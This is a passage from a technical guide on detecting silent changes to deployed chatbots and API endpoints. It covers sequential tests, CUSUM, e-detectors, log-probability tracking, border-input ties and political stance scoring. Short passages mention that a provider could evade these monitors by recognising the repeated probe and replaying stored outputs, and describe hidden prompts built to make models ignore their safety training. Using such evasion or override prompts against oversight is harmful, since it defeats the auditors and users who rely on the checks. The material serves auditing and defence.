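Ville's inequality limits how often wealth rises by chance, but wealth can still fall. If the gambler in the earlier example keeps making the same bets against an unchanged model, a typical 100 prompts bring 25 gains and 25 losses, which multiply wealth by (1.2 × 0.8)²⁵, or 0.36. After about 450 prompts, wealth is down to 0.01. A network that learns there is nothing to find will bet less and lose less, but a tolerance of 0.005 reduces wealth to 0.01 in about 920 prompts even if the network places no bets.

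When the model changes, the gambler has to win back these losses first. The table assumes growth of 1% per prompt before the tolerance, and a threshold of 20.

| Wealth when the change begins | Tolerance | Prompts until the alarm | Weeks at 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 301 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 605 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 764 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1,535 | 7.7 |

The network can add to the delay. It trains on all earlier scores, so after a year without change, the first weeks of changed answers are only a small part of its training data. Richter and colleagues' experiments avoided both problems because the two models already differed at the first prompt, whereas an auditor watching for a sudden change doesn't know when it will come.

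### CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, for factories, where a machine may go wrong at any time. Each week, the auditor subtracts the baseline average and a small allowance from the result, then adds the difference to a running total. Whenever the total falls below zero, the auditor resets it to zero so that a quiet spell doesn't delay detection of a later rise. A second total tracks downward movements.

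Suppose 50% of baseline answers on a topic favour one side, and the weekly share has a standard deviation of 5 points. A common choice for the allowance is half a standard deviation, here 2.5 points, and the auditor might raise an alarm when a total reaches 25. If an edit lifts the share to 60%, each week adds 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 points on average, so the total reaches 30 in the fourth week and sets off the alarm. A jump to 80% would set it off in the first week.

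CUSUM controls the average run length, which *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) defines as the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Like any such method, it will eventually raise a false alarm. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. The table gives standard approximations for the example, assuming that weekly results are independent and normally distributed.

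| Threshold | Weeks between false alarms, one topic | Weeks between false alarms, 12 topics | Weeks to detect a 5-point shift | Weeks to detect a 10-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 170 | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| 25 points | 470 | 39 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 points | 1,290 | 107 | 12 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 makes false alarms more than seven times rarer and delays the detection of a 10-point shift by only about a week. These figures also depend on the auditor knowing the true baseline average. An average of eight rounds is typically off by about 1.8 points, and CUSUM treats that error as a small permanent shift. With a threshold of 25, an error of this size would cut the time between false alarms on one topic from 470 weeks to about 80. A longer baseline therefore helps more here than a finely tuned threshold.

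### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, combine CUSUM's fresh starts with betting, so the auditor need not assume a normal distribution. A new gambler with 1 unit enters every week, and each one bets that the change began in that week. The auditor follows either the richest gambler (the CUSUM version) or the total wealth of all of them (the Shiryaev–Roberts version, named after two statisticians). If *L* is the week's multiplier and *M* the previous value, the new value is

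- CUSUM: *L* × max(*M*, 1)
- Shiryaev–Roberts: *L* × (*M* + 1)

In the following example, wealth is multiplied by 0.4 in each of four quiet weeks. The model then changes, and wealth grows by 1% per prompt, which multiplies it by 7.3 each week.

| Week | Single gambler | CUSUM version | Shiryaev–Roberts version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (last quiet week) | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 54 | 96 |
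| 7 | 10 | 392 | 707 |

A threshold of 52 guarantees an average of at least 52 weeks between false alarms on the topic. Both versions cross it in week 6, when the single gambler has just recovered the original stake. With a threshold of 520, or ten years, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raises its alarm in week 7 and the CUSUM version in week 8. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version because, at the same threshold, it is never slower and has the same guarantee.

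An average of one false alarm a year is a much weaker guarantee than a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life. The auditor can get the stronger guarantee by giving the gamblers smaller stakes that add up to no more than 1, but a late change then takes longer to detect. If the gambler of week *j* receives 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)), the week 100 gambler starts with about 0.0001. If that stake grows by 1% per prompt, it takes about 1,230 prompts to reach 20, compared with 371 for the week 1 gambler's stake.

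### Reporting which topics changed

Averaging e-detectors across topics gives an alarm for the whole set, but identifying which topics changed takes more evidence. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that the usual standards conflict. Auditors of many topics often want to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. But a monitor with a finite average run length, however long, will eventually raise an alarm even if no topic changes, and every change it reports is then false.

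Their compromise divides the allowed error rate by the expected length of monitoring. For a false discovery rate of 5% over an expected 52 weeks, they would set α to 0.05/52, or about 0.001. With 12 topics, one that changes alone must reach 12/α = 12,480. If three change together, each must reach a third of that. At 1% growth per prompt, a single topic takes about 950 prompts, or nearly five weeks. An auditor could start reading answers when the quicker overall alarm goes off, and keep the stricter threshold for public claims about a topic.

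### Recent uses on language models

Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that providers and auditors should monitor a deployed model for sudden shifts, for example in how often it refuses. Few researchers have tried this on real changes to a service.

When a company uses one language model as a judge to score another's answers, a falling score can mean that the product got worse or that the judge changed. Li had the judge rescore a fixed set of 200 human-graded answers, and ran separate betting-based tests for whether it had become harsher or more lenient. Because the answers never changed, any lasting shift in the scores had to come from the judge.

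When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, average scores rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The betting test detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, typically after about 100 rescored answers. A method related to CUSUM, calibrated on unchanged data, detected it in 8% and 40% of runs. An auditor who relies on a judge model can use the same safeguard by regularly rescoring a set of stored answers.

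Li also found that the monitor detected a mild fall in quality confined to one subject when it tracked each subject separately, but missed it when it pooled all subjects. This supports keeping a separate bet for each of the 12 topics.

Zhou and colleagues monitored an AI system that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, using notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Betting-based monitors that kept updating their estimate of what had changed detected the update much faster than monitors that used a fixed measure. One version used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the notes. It was slower than a version based on embeddings, but hospital staff found it more useful because it showed that the drafts had become more concise and better organised.

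Settings that work for one model may fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o mini to detect when answers get worse during long conversations. Without any changes, the rule caught 6 of 18 such conversations on Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. An auditor who monitors several chatbots should therefore calibrate the rule separately for each one.

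The choice of score can also matter more than how it is accumulated. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same ideas within a single answer to detect when a model starts inventing facts. A simple CUSUM took 41 tokens to raise an alarm, while a better score for each token took 18 without any accumulation.

### When the guarantee does not hold

Every guarantee in this section depends on assumptions about how answers behave when nothing has changed. The betting test assumes that old and new answers then come from the same distribution, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show that a monitor can fail badly when such assumptions don't hold. They used a betting monitor to watch the errors of forecasting models for data such as weather and electricity use. The theory allowed for false alarms in about 7 of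 135 runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in all 135. E-detectors also raised an alarm in every run, even with a threshold of 100,000.

Some of those alarms may reflect real changes in the weather or in electricity use, since nobody had shown that the data were stable. But the full system, which keeps adjusting itself in response to its own errors, also raised a false alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data containing no change. When Han and Qu gave the same monitor independent random scores instead, it raised at most 1 alarm in 60 runs, so the formula itself was sound.

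An auditor's questions do not feed back into the chatbot in this way. But Tschisgale and Wulff found daily and weekly rhythms, and if the baseline covered different hours from the new answers, a gambler could learn to profit from those rhythms. Spreading each round over a full week removes most of this risk, and a small tolerance can absorb some of the rest.

Han and Qu recommend testing the monitor itself on data known to be unchanged. In the running example, the auditor could store the first four baseline weeks and replay the other four as if they were new. If wealth climbs on several of the 12 topics, the auditor cannot trust the threshold. Four weeks without an alarm would be far too few to confirm that false alarms come only once a year. For a longer trial, the auditor can run the same monitor on an open model on a private server, where nobody else can change the weights or the system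 prompt.

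## Cheap frequent checks for any change at all

A full round in the running example contains 2,400 answers and takes about 48 hours to collect, so running one every day is impractical. A check that only tests whether the provider is still serving the same model can be far smaller. It doesn't need questions about politics, because after retraining, a model responds slightly differently to almost any input, even a single letter. Researchers have built such checks using samples of ordinary text, the model's probabilities for a single output token, and inputs for which two tokens tie as the most likely output.

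### Comparing samples of text

Many companies host open models such as Llama, and their customers cannot see whether a host has altered the weights to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for such changes. The customer collects answers from the host's endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could come from the same model. An auditor of a closed model has no trusted copy, but can use the endpoint's earlier answers instead.

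The test needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues chose a simple one, which lines up two answers and counts the positions where both have the same token. The distance between two batches is then

(average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new answers).

Suppose the old answers are "Taxes pay for schools" and "Taxes pay for roads", which match in three of four positions, giving a similarity of 0.75. The new answers are "Cuts help small firms" and "Cuts help small towns", which also have a similarity of 0.75 to each other but 0 to either old answer. The distance is 0.75 + 0.75 − 0 = 1.5. If the model had not changed, an old and a new answer would be as similar as two old ones, and the distance would be close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the batches, as in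 the embedding test, shows how large a distance can arise by chance.

This kernel does not measure meaning. If the new model began every answer with "Well", each later word would shift by one place and no position would match, although the content would be the same. But the kernel works with few answers. A kernel that counted only identical texts would need far more, because two long answers are hardly ever identical.

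Gao and colleagues asked five open models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten answers per passage. They then altered the models by storing the weights less precisely or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test had a median power of 77.4% against these alterations. Its power was much lower against the mildest alteration, which reduced each weight from 32 bits to 16.

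The test also detected further training of Llama 3 8B on computer code. After only 42 training steps, it caught the change more than half the time using the Wikipedia passages, which were unrelated to code. This supports the idea that an auditor can detect retraining by asking questions unrelated to the new training data.

Other results on reduced precision are less encouraging. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of the three methods, which included a kernel distance, reliably detected 8-bit versions of a Gemma and a Mistral model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that detection depends on the model and the question, and that its text-based test detects small changes in temperature no better than chance.

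In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints from nine companies and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which co-author Liang co-founded, passed every test, and the researchers say they shared nothing with the company before publication. The tests compared endpoints with a published model and did not track changes over time. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The Wikipedia test cost 14 cents on the most expensive endpoint, so running it there every hour would cost about $1,200 a year.

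### Reading the probabilities behind one token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reduces the cost by using log probabilities, which some endpoints return along with the text. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a possible next token. For example, a probability of 0.60 has a log probability of −0.51, and 0.57 has −0.56. These endpoints usually return values for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

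Log probabilities contain much more information than the chosen token does. Suppose retraining lowers one token's probability from 0.60 to 0.57. An auditor who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 4,200 answers before the change and 4,200 after it for an 80% chance of detecting it. An auditor who saw the log probability could compare its average over ten requests before the change and ten after. If it varies between identical requests with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.009, and the retraining lowers the log probability by 0.05, nearly six times as much.

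These values vary slightly with batch size and hardware, so the auditor compares averages:

1. Send the letter "x" and ask for one token of output. Repeat this, say, ten times in each period.
2. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one list, use the lowest value in that list, since the missing value cannot be higher.
3. Find the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences across all tokens.
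4. Run a permutation test on the result by shuffling the requests between the two periods.

The letter "x" has no special property. The researchers compared 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longer ones performed only slightly better.

### Watching a tie

Many endpoints return no log probabilities. For these, Chauvin and colleagues developed B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which needs only one token of text from each request. It uses border inputs, which are prompts on which two or more tokens tie as the most likely. At a temperature close to zero, an ordinary prompt always produces the same token, but a border input produces each of the tied tokens some of the time. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the prompt then produces the same token every time.

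The low temperature makes the method sensitive. At temperature T, the software raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. Suppose a change to the model makes one token 1% more likely relative to its rival. The table shows that token's share of the answers before and after the change, for a prompt on which the two tokens started out equally likely and for one on which the token was already 1.5 times as likely as its rival.

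| Temperature | Tied prompt | Untied prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 60% → 60.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 98.3% → 98.5% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → over 99.99% | 100% → 100% |

At temperature 1, the auditor would need more than 600,000 answers from each period to detect the change reliably, but at 0.001 a handful would be enough. For a very small change, halving the temperature roughly doubles the shift in the tied prompt's shares, while the random variation stays the same as in a coin toss. The temperature can be halved indefinitely without reaching zero, so in theory the sensitivity grows without bound. On the untied prompt, a low temperature hides the change, because the model picks the same token before and after it.

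Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties between probabilities, although in theory two probabilities should almost never be equal. They attribute the ties to rounding and to variation between identical requests. This imprecision presumably limits the method, since a change much smaller than the rounding error may not break a tie.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each, at the lowest temperature available, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two answers are tied as equally likely, all three samples will agree with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so the search misses a quarter of these ties. Three samples per prompt is still the most efficient choice unless more than three-quarters of the candidates are ties. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times as a baseline.

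The same 25% causes a problem when the auditor checks for a change. Suppose the baseline for one border input contains 25 answers of "A" and 25 of "B", and a new check returns A, A, A. The tie may have broken, but an intact tie would also give three identical answers a quarter of the time. Three samples from one prompt are too little evidence, so Chauvin and colleagues average the results over five prompts.

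For each prompt, they calculate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares. Three identical answers give (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives (1/6 + 1/6)/2, or about 0.17. If all five ties are intact, the five-prompt average is typically about 0.25. It reaches 0.5 only if every prompt gives three identical answers, which has a probability of (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. If all five ties have broken, the average is at least 0.5 in every check. An hourly check would reach 0.5 by chance about nine times a year, so the auditor should wait for the result to persist before raising an alarm.

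### TinyChange

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* introduced TinyChange, a benchmark for comparing detection methods on open models with small, known alterations. The researchers made 58 altered copies of each of five models, 290 in all. They trained some copies on between 1 and 512 real conversations, updating either all the weights or, with a technique called LoRA, only a small set of added weights. In other copies, they deleted a fraction of the weights, starting at 1 in 1,024, or added random noise to the weights.

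They scored each method by the area under the curve, which is the chance that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a higher test result than comparing the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The two rival methods were Model Equality Testing and a comparison of accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra.

| Method | Area under the curve | 95% confidence interval | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
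|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the evidence that tracking is more accurate overall is weak, but the difference in cost is beyond doubt. Tracking was also clearly better at detecting the smallest alterations. It reached an area of 0.9 with only 1 in 1,024 weights deleted, while the algebra questions needed 1 in 16 and Model Equality Testing needed half. No method detected LoRA training easily, probably because it changes the weights so little. In one model, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a single step of full training.

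These averages depend on the mix of alterations in the benchmark. Model Equality Testing's average of 0.670 partly reflects how many tiny ones are included, and is consistent with its good results on the larger alterations Gao and colleagues tried. TinyChange and the winning method have the same designers.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on a larger version of the benchmark, with nine models and a wider range of alterations. It reached an area under the curve of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best text-only rival reached 0.61 at the same price. A variant of Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 reached 0.88, but cost $67. B3IT still scored 0.87 after a single step of full training.

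The $0.14 and $2.20 figures are not directly comparable. The first covers log probability tracking with one request an hour, so collecting ten new samples after a change takes ten hours. The second covers a complete B3IT check of 15 requests every hour. Collecting ten new samples every hour for log probability tracking would cost about $1.40 a year. Both methods are cheap enough that price should not decide between them.

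### What the checks found on real endpoints

Log probability tracking monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. Each check compared the latest 24 samples with the previous 24. It flagged a change only if the result was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and greater than 1.0. This method found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, one endpoint-year means one endpoint monitored for a year, or two for six months each.

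| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Four others | 17 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

The average is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open models, whose users might expect a host not to change them. Finding no changes at OpenAI is reassuring, but this could easily happen with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

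The benchmark suggests that the method can be far more sensitive than this rule was. A result of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by an average factor of about 2.7, so the researchers probably left out many smaller changes on purpose. The rule was also slow. A change that lasted 16 hours, like Grok's in July 2025, would fill at most 16 of the 24 samples, so it would shift the average by at most two-thirds of its full size. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real updates. In one case, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the host's software converts tokens into text.

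For B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues first measured how common ties are by searching for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints, serving 78 models. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. Including models that must write out some reasoning before they answer raised the share to 78%, at extra cost. Two endpoints hid their reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token.

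A separate run of B3IT checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which was confirmed by a public changelog. Over 3.3 endpoint-years, that is a rate of 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the other run, but the two runs used different endpoints and rules. B3IT's rule counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four, so it would have missed any change that a provider reversed within three days.

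Leshin and colleagues ran their own monitor, which compares embeddings of very short answers, on several hosts of the open model Kimi K2. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, was completely stable, while DeepInfra's set off an alarm at nearly every check. An alarm therefore means little without a record of how often that endpoint has set off alarms before.

### What an alarm leaves open

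All these checks show only that the responses have probably changed. A shift in the probabilities of the tokens that follow "x", or a broken tie between two arbitrary words, doesn't reveal the topic or political direction of the change. The alarm could be identical whether a provider taught its model to favour one party or fixed a fault in the model's arithmetic.

A detected change may not involve the model. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm about the host Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* argues that users should be told about such changes too, because they can affect the reproducibility of research. That is reasonable for a software developer, but an auditor looking for political steering would consider a hardware change a false alarm.

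A check that finds no change is also hard to interpret. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing on services that resell access to well-known models, warns that passing the test does not certify the service, because the test covers only the samples the auditor collected. A check that sends only "x" cannot reveal a limit that applies only to certain subjects, such as the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5. It would also be likely to miss a fault that affects few requests, as Anthropic's routing fault did at first, because one odd value among 24 would hardly change the average.

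A provider could also recognise the identical one-letter message sent every hour and treat it differently, for example by storing the old log probabilities and returning them again. The researchers think this is unlikely, because being discovered would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. But nobody has tested how easily a provider could evade B3IT or log probability tracking this way.

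Access is a more immediate problem. Of 710 working endpoints the team reached through OpenRouter, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, including all of xAI's available models and several of OpenAI's. Providers can also withdraw access. On 24 September 2025, requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began to fail through OpenRouter, though they still worked through OpenAI's own API. Contracts may be another obstacle. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that six of nine major providers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through clauses about competing products that could also cover benchmarking.

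### System prompts

TinyChange alters only a model's weights, so the area of 0.915 does not measure how often log probability tracking would detect a new line in a system prompt. Tracking should often detect one, because the model calculates the first token's probabilities from text that includes the system prompt, and almost any edit should shift them a little. This shift should also help B3IT, because it would tend to break ties.

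The best evidence comes from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests a different check. A model has to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models favour different options even when told to choose at random, so the pattern of choices helps to identify them. An audit collects 50 answers to each of five such questions and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question. For four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The researchers secretly replaced one model with another in 240 pairings of 16 models, and the check nearly always gave strong evidence of a difference.

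They then kept the model the same and changed its instructions or settings, running 100 audits for each variation. Minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a lower limit on answer length, set off an alarm in at most 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5, but some did so frequently on the other three models. An instruction to answer in lower case set off an alarm in nearly every audit of DeepSeek Flash. Larger changes, such as a new persona or a long but irrelevant introduction, always set off an alarm on GPT-6 Sol. Most also did so on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash, but some never did.

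Such a check can therefore react to a harmless instruction and miss a substantial one, and the auditor cannot predict which from the size of the edit. None of the instructions was political. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* comes closer to testing a hostile edit, using hidden prompts designed to make two open models ignore their safety training. The paper's test detected these prompts better than a kernel distance did in all six combinations. But, as Miao and colleagues point out, that test requires a local copy of the original model, which an auditor of a closed chatbot doesn't have.

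An even larger gap is that the endpoint may not use the chatbot's system prompt at all. Both papers on cheap monitoring cite the Grok incidents of 2025 as a reason for it, but those changes were made to the version of Grok on X, so a check on xAI's endpoint could have missed them. Auditors also can't rely on providers to explain how the chatbot and the API are related. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that offer both, and none disclosed which dated version of the model the chatbot was using.

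Log probability tracking and B3IT don't transfer easily to the chatbot, since chat interfaces generally don't show log probabilities or let users set the temperature. The questions about letters and colours need only text, so an auditor could ask them there. At the running example's rate of 150 questions in three hours, the 250 requests would take five hours, so the auditor could run the check daily. But Miao and colleagues tested endpoints, not chatbots. A provider might include today's date in the system prompt, for instance, which would change the text before the question every day. The auditor would first have to find out whether that alone sets off alarms.

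### Using an alarm to start fuller questioning

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* proposes running its method often, as a first stage that triggers a more thorough investigation when it detects a change. In the running example, the auditor could check the endpoint every hour and continue the weekly round of 2,400 answers. After an alarm, the auditor would repeat the check with new samples to rule out a temporary fault, then start an extra round immediately, because the provider might soon reverse the change.

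The extra round should cover both products. On the endpoint, the auditor can send all the probe questions at once, as far as the provider's rate limits allow. These answers are useful only if the auditor already has a baseline from the endpoint, because the endpoint's answers can differ from the chatbot's even when nothing has changed. In the chatbot, the auditor can sensibly start with the ten contested topics. Three hours is long enough to collect 15 answers per topic, which can reveal a shift of about 36 percentage points from the 1,600 baseline answers on that topic. After 12 hours, the auditor has 60 answers per topic and can detect a shift of about 18 points. Both figures assume that half of the baseline answers favour one side, and ignore variation from week to week. An auditor who started promptly could therefore record a large change even if the provider withdrew it after 16 hours.

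At the rates found in the two field runs, an endpoint would trigger only one to three extra rounds a year. But an endpoint as unstable as DeepInfra's would trigger them constantly unless the auditor set the threshold from that endpoint's own history, as the 12-standard-deviation rule does.

After each confirmed change, the auditor also needs a new baseline for the cheap check. Log probability tracking requires new values for the same "x". B3IT may require a search for new ties, because the change has probably broken the old ones, and a prompt that is a tie on one model is hardly more likely than other prompts to be a tie on another. Chauvin and colleagues put the average cost of finding and sampling a set of ties at less than half a cent.

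The weekly round has to continue even when the hourly check detects no change. Otherwise, the auditor would miss every change confined to the chatbot's own instructions, and would have no recent chatbot answers to compare with when the hourly check did detect a change.

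## Working out which way the model moved

An alarm from the embedding test or the hourly check does not show which side of an issue a chatbot has moved towards. To find out, the auditor gives each answer a stance score, whose sign shows which side the answer favours and whose size shows how strongly, and compares the average score before and after the alarm.

### Scoring an answer

The auditor first defines the scale. For immigration, +1 could mean that an answer clearly favours admitting more people, −1 that it clearly favours admitting fewer, and 0 that it favours neither. The auditor has to write these definitions down before anyone reads the new answers, because someone who has seen the answers may adjust the definitions to fit them.

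*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities instead of a single verdict. A judge model, GPT-4o, assigns separate probabilities that an answer supports, is neutral towards or opposes a position on the topic. The stance score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. An answer with probabilities of 0.5 for support, 0.3 for neutral and 0.2 for opposition scores 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3.

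An average score of zero can mean that every answer is neutral or that half the answers support something and half oppose it, so the auditor should also record the shares of supporting, neutral and opposing answers. The auditor should count refusals separately, because scoring them as zero would make a chatbot that stopped answering appear to have moved to the centre.

A stance score can also miss when a model helps one side more willingly than the other. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It gave a long list of harms for Christianity, but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms. Neither answer takes a position on a policy.

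Phan and colleagues measure how evenly a model treats such pairs. On their measure of even framing, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4% and Grok 4.3 scored 25.2%. The lower score means less even treatment, but it doesn't show which side benefited. To find the direction, an auditor can rate the help given to each side separately and subtract one rating from the other.

### Human coders, AI judges and party positions

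People can score the answers, but only slowly, and they often disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared people with AI models on yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 models each classified 100 texts per study, using the same written instructions. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

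| Studies | Agreement among the three students | Agreement between students and models, excluding the oldest model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models mostly struggled with the same texts as the students. Recent models agreed with the students more than paid online workers did. The students had no training for the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably agree more often. None of the tasks involved scoring a chatbot's long answer for political direction, which may be harder.

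Better instructions helped both people and models. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. An auditor should therefore test the scoring instructions on a small sample first. An AI judge can then score every answer, while people check a random sample and the answers on which two AI judges disagree.

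In one such check, two of the *Value Drifts* researchers reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%. If a judge randomly picked the wrong side for 8% of answers, averages would shrink to 84% of their true size, and a real change of −0.25 would appear as −0.21.

Phan and colleagues gave their judge two reference answers on each topic, one leaning left and one leaning right. The judge placed each new answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5. The reference answers make the ends of the scale concrete, but an AI model wrote them, and if one were more extreme than the other, the midpoint would be in the wrong place. This matters less for measuring change, because the midpoint is the same before and after.

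The judge, human or AI, should not know when the chatbot wrote an answer, because a judge who expects a shift to the right may see one that isn't there. The auditor can remove dates and model names, shuffle the old and new answers together, and submit each one separately. An answer that mentions a recent event still shows when it was written.

An auditor can compare a model's choices with party positions without using a judge. Voting-advice questionnaires, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, list political statements and compare a person's replies with those of the parties. Suppose a chatbot agrees with Party A on 26 of 40 statements and with Party B on 18. Its score is (26 − 18)/40 = +0.20. If it later agrees with A on 20 and B on 23, the score is −0.08, and the chatbot has moved towards B. The auditor has to keep using the parties' original replies, because otherwise the score could change when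 a party changes its position.

RC Trust's *Tracking AI Bias as Language Models Evolve* (2026) mentions a study that found systematic biases in AI tools' responses to the Wahl-O-Mat. Phan and colleagues did something similar for the United States. They asked models to choose between policy proposals, then placed the models on a map beside politicians and party platforms. Scores like these are easy to explain to the public, but they depend on forced choices and miss changes of emphasis, so they work best as a check on the judge's scores.

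### When the judge itself changes

Suppose a judge model gives a chatbot's answers on immigration an average stance score of +0.10. If the company that runs the judge then updates it, and the new version scores every answer 0.25 lower, the next average will be −0.15 even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The auditor would wrongly report that the chatbot's politics had suddenly shifted.

Judges change in ways that matter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change in a judge, each with a different remedy.

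| Change in the judge | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| All scores shift together | The average moves, but the ranking of the texts stays the same | Convert old scores to the new scale |
| The judge weighs qualities differently | Texts change places in the ranking | Score the old texts again |
| The judge stops telling texts apart | Most texts get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

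Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Zhang and Yang classify this mainly as a shift of the first kind, yet 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Adding a constant would correct the average but leave many individual scores wrong. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score but wrote specific comments on each. A political monitor that used such a judge would show almost no change, however much the chatbot's behaviour changed.

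The safest remedy is to have one judge rescore the old and new answers in the same batch. Any constant bias in the judge cancels out when the auditor subtracts one average from the other. Rescoring is cheap if the auditor has kept the full answers. Rescoring all 19,200 answers from the eight baseline weeks would cost about $30 at the price Li gives for a strong judge, about $0.0016 per text.

In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) recommend open models because researchers can save the exact version and run it again years later. They cite experiments in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks over several months. Labels from commercial models varied more between rounds than those from human coders, while labels from a locally installed Llama model varied less.

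A saved judge can still be consistently wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran Gemma 4 three times on a political advertising task, and it scored 0.513, 0.512 and 0.514 on a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1. They also show that using a different model to do the measuring can reverse the sign of a later statistical result. An auditor should therefore repeat the scoring with a judge from another developer, and should not announce a direction if the two judges give different ones.

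An auditor who has to use a commercial judge can monitor it with the fixed set of human-graded answers described earlier. If the alarms for the chatbot and the judge go off close together, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge. Li tested the rule by giving the judge a stricter prompt, which made the monitored system appear to get worse. The rule identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another.

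### The running example

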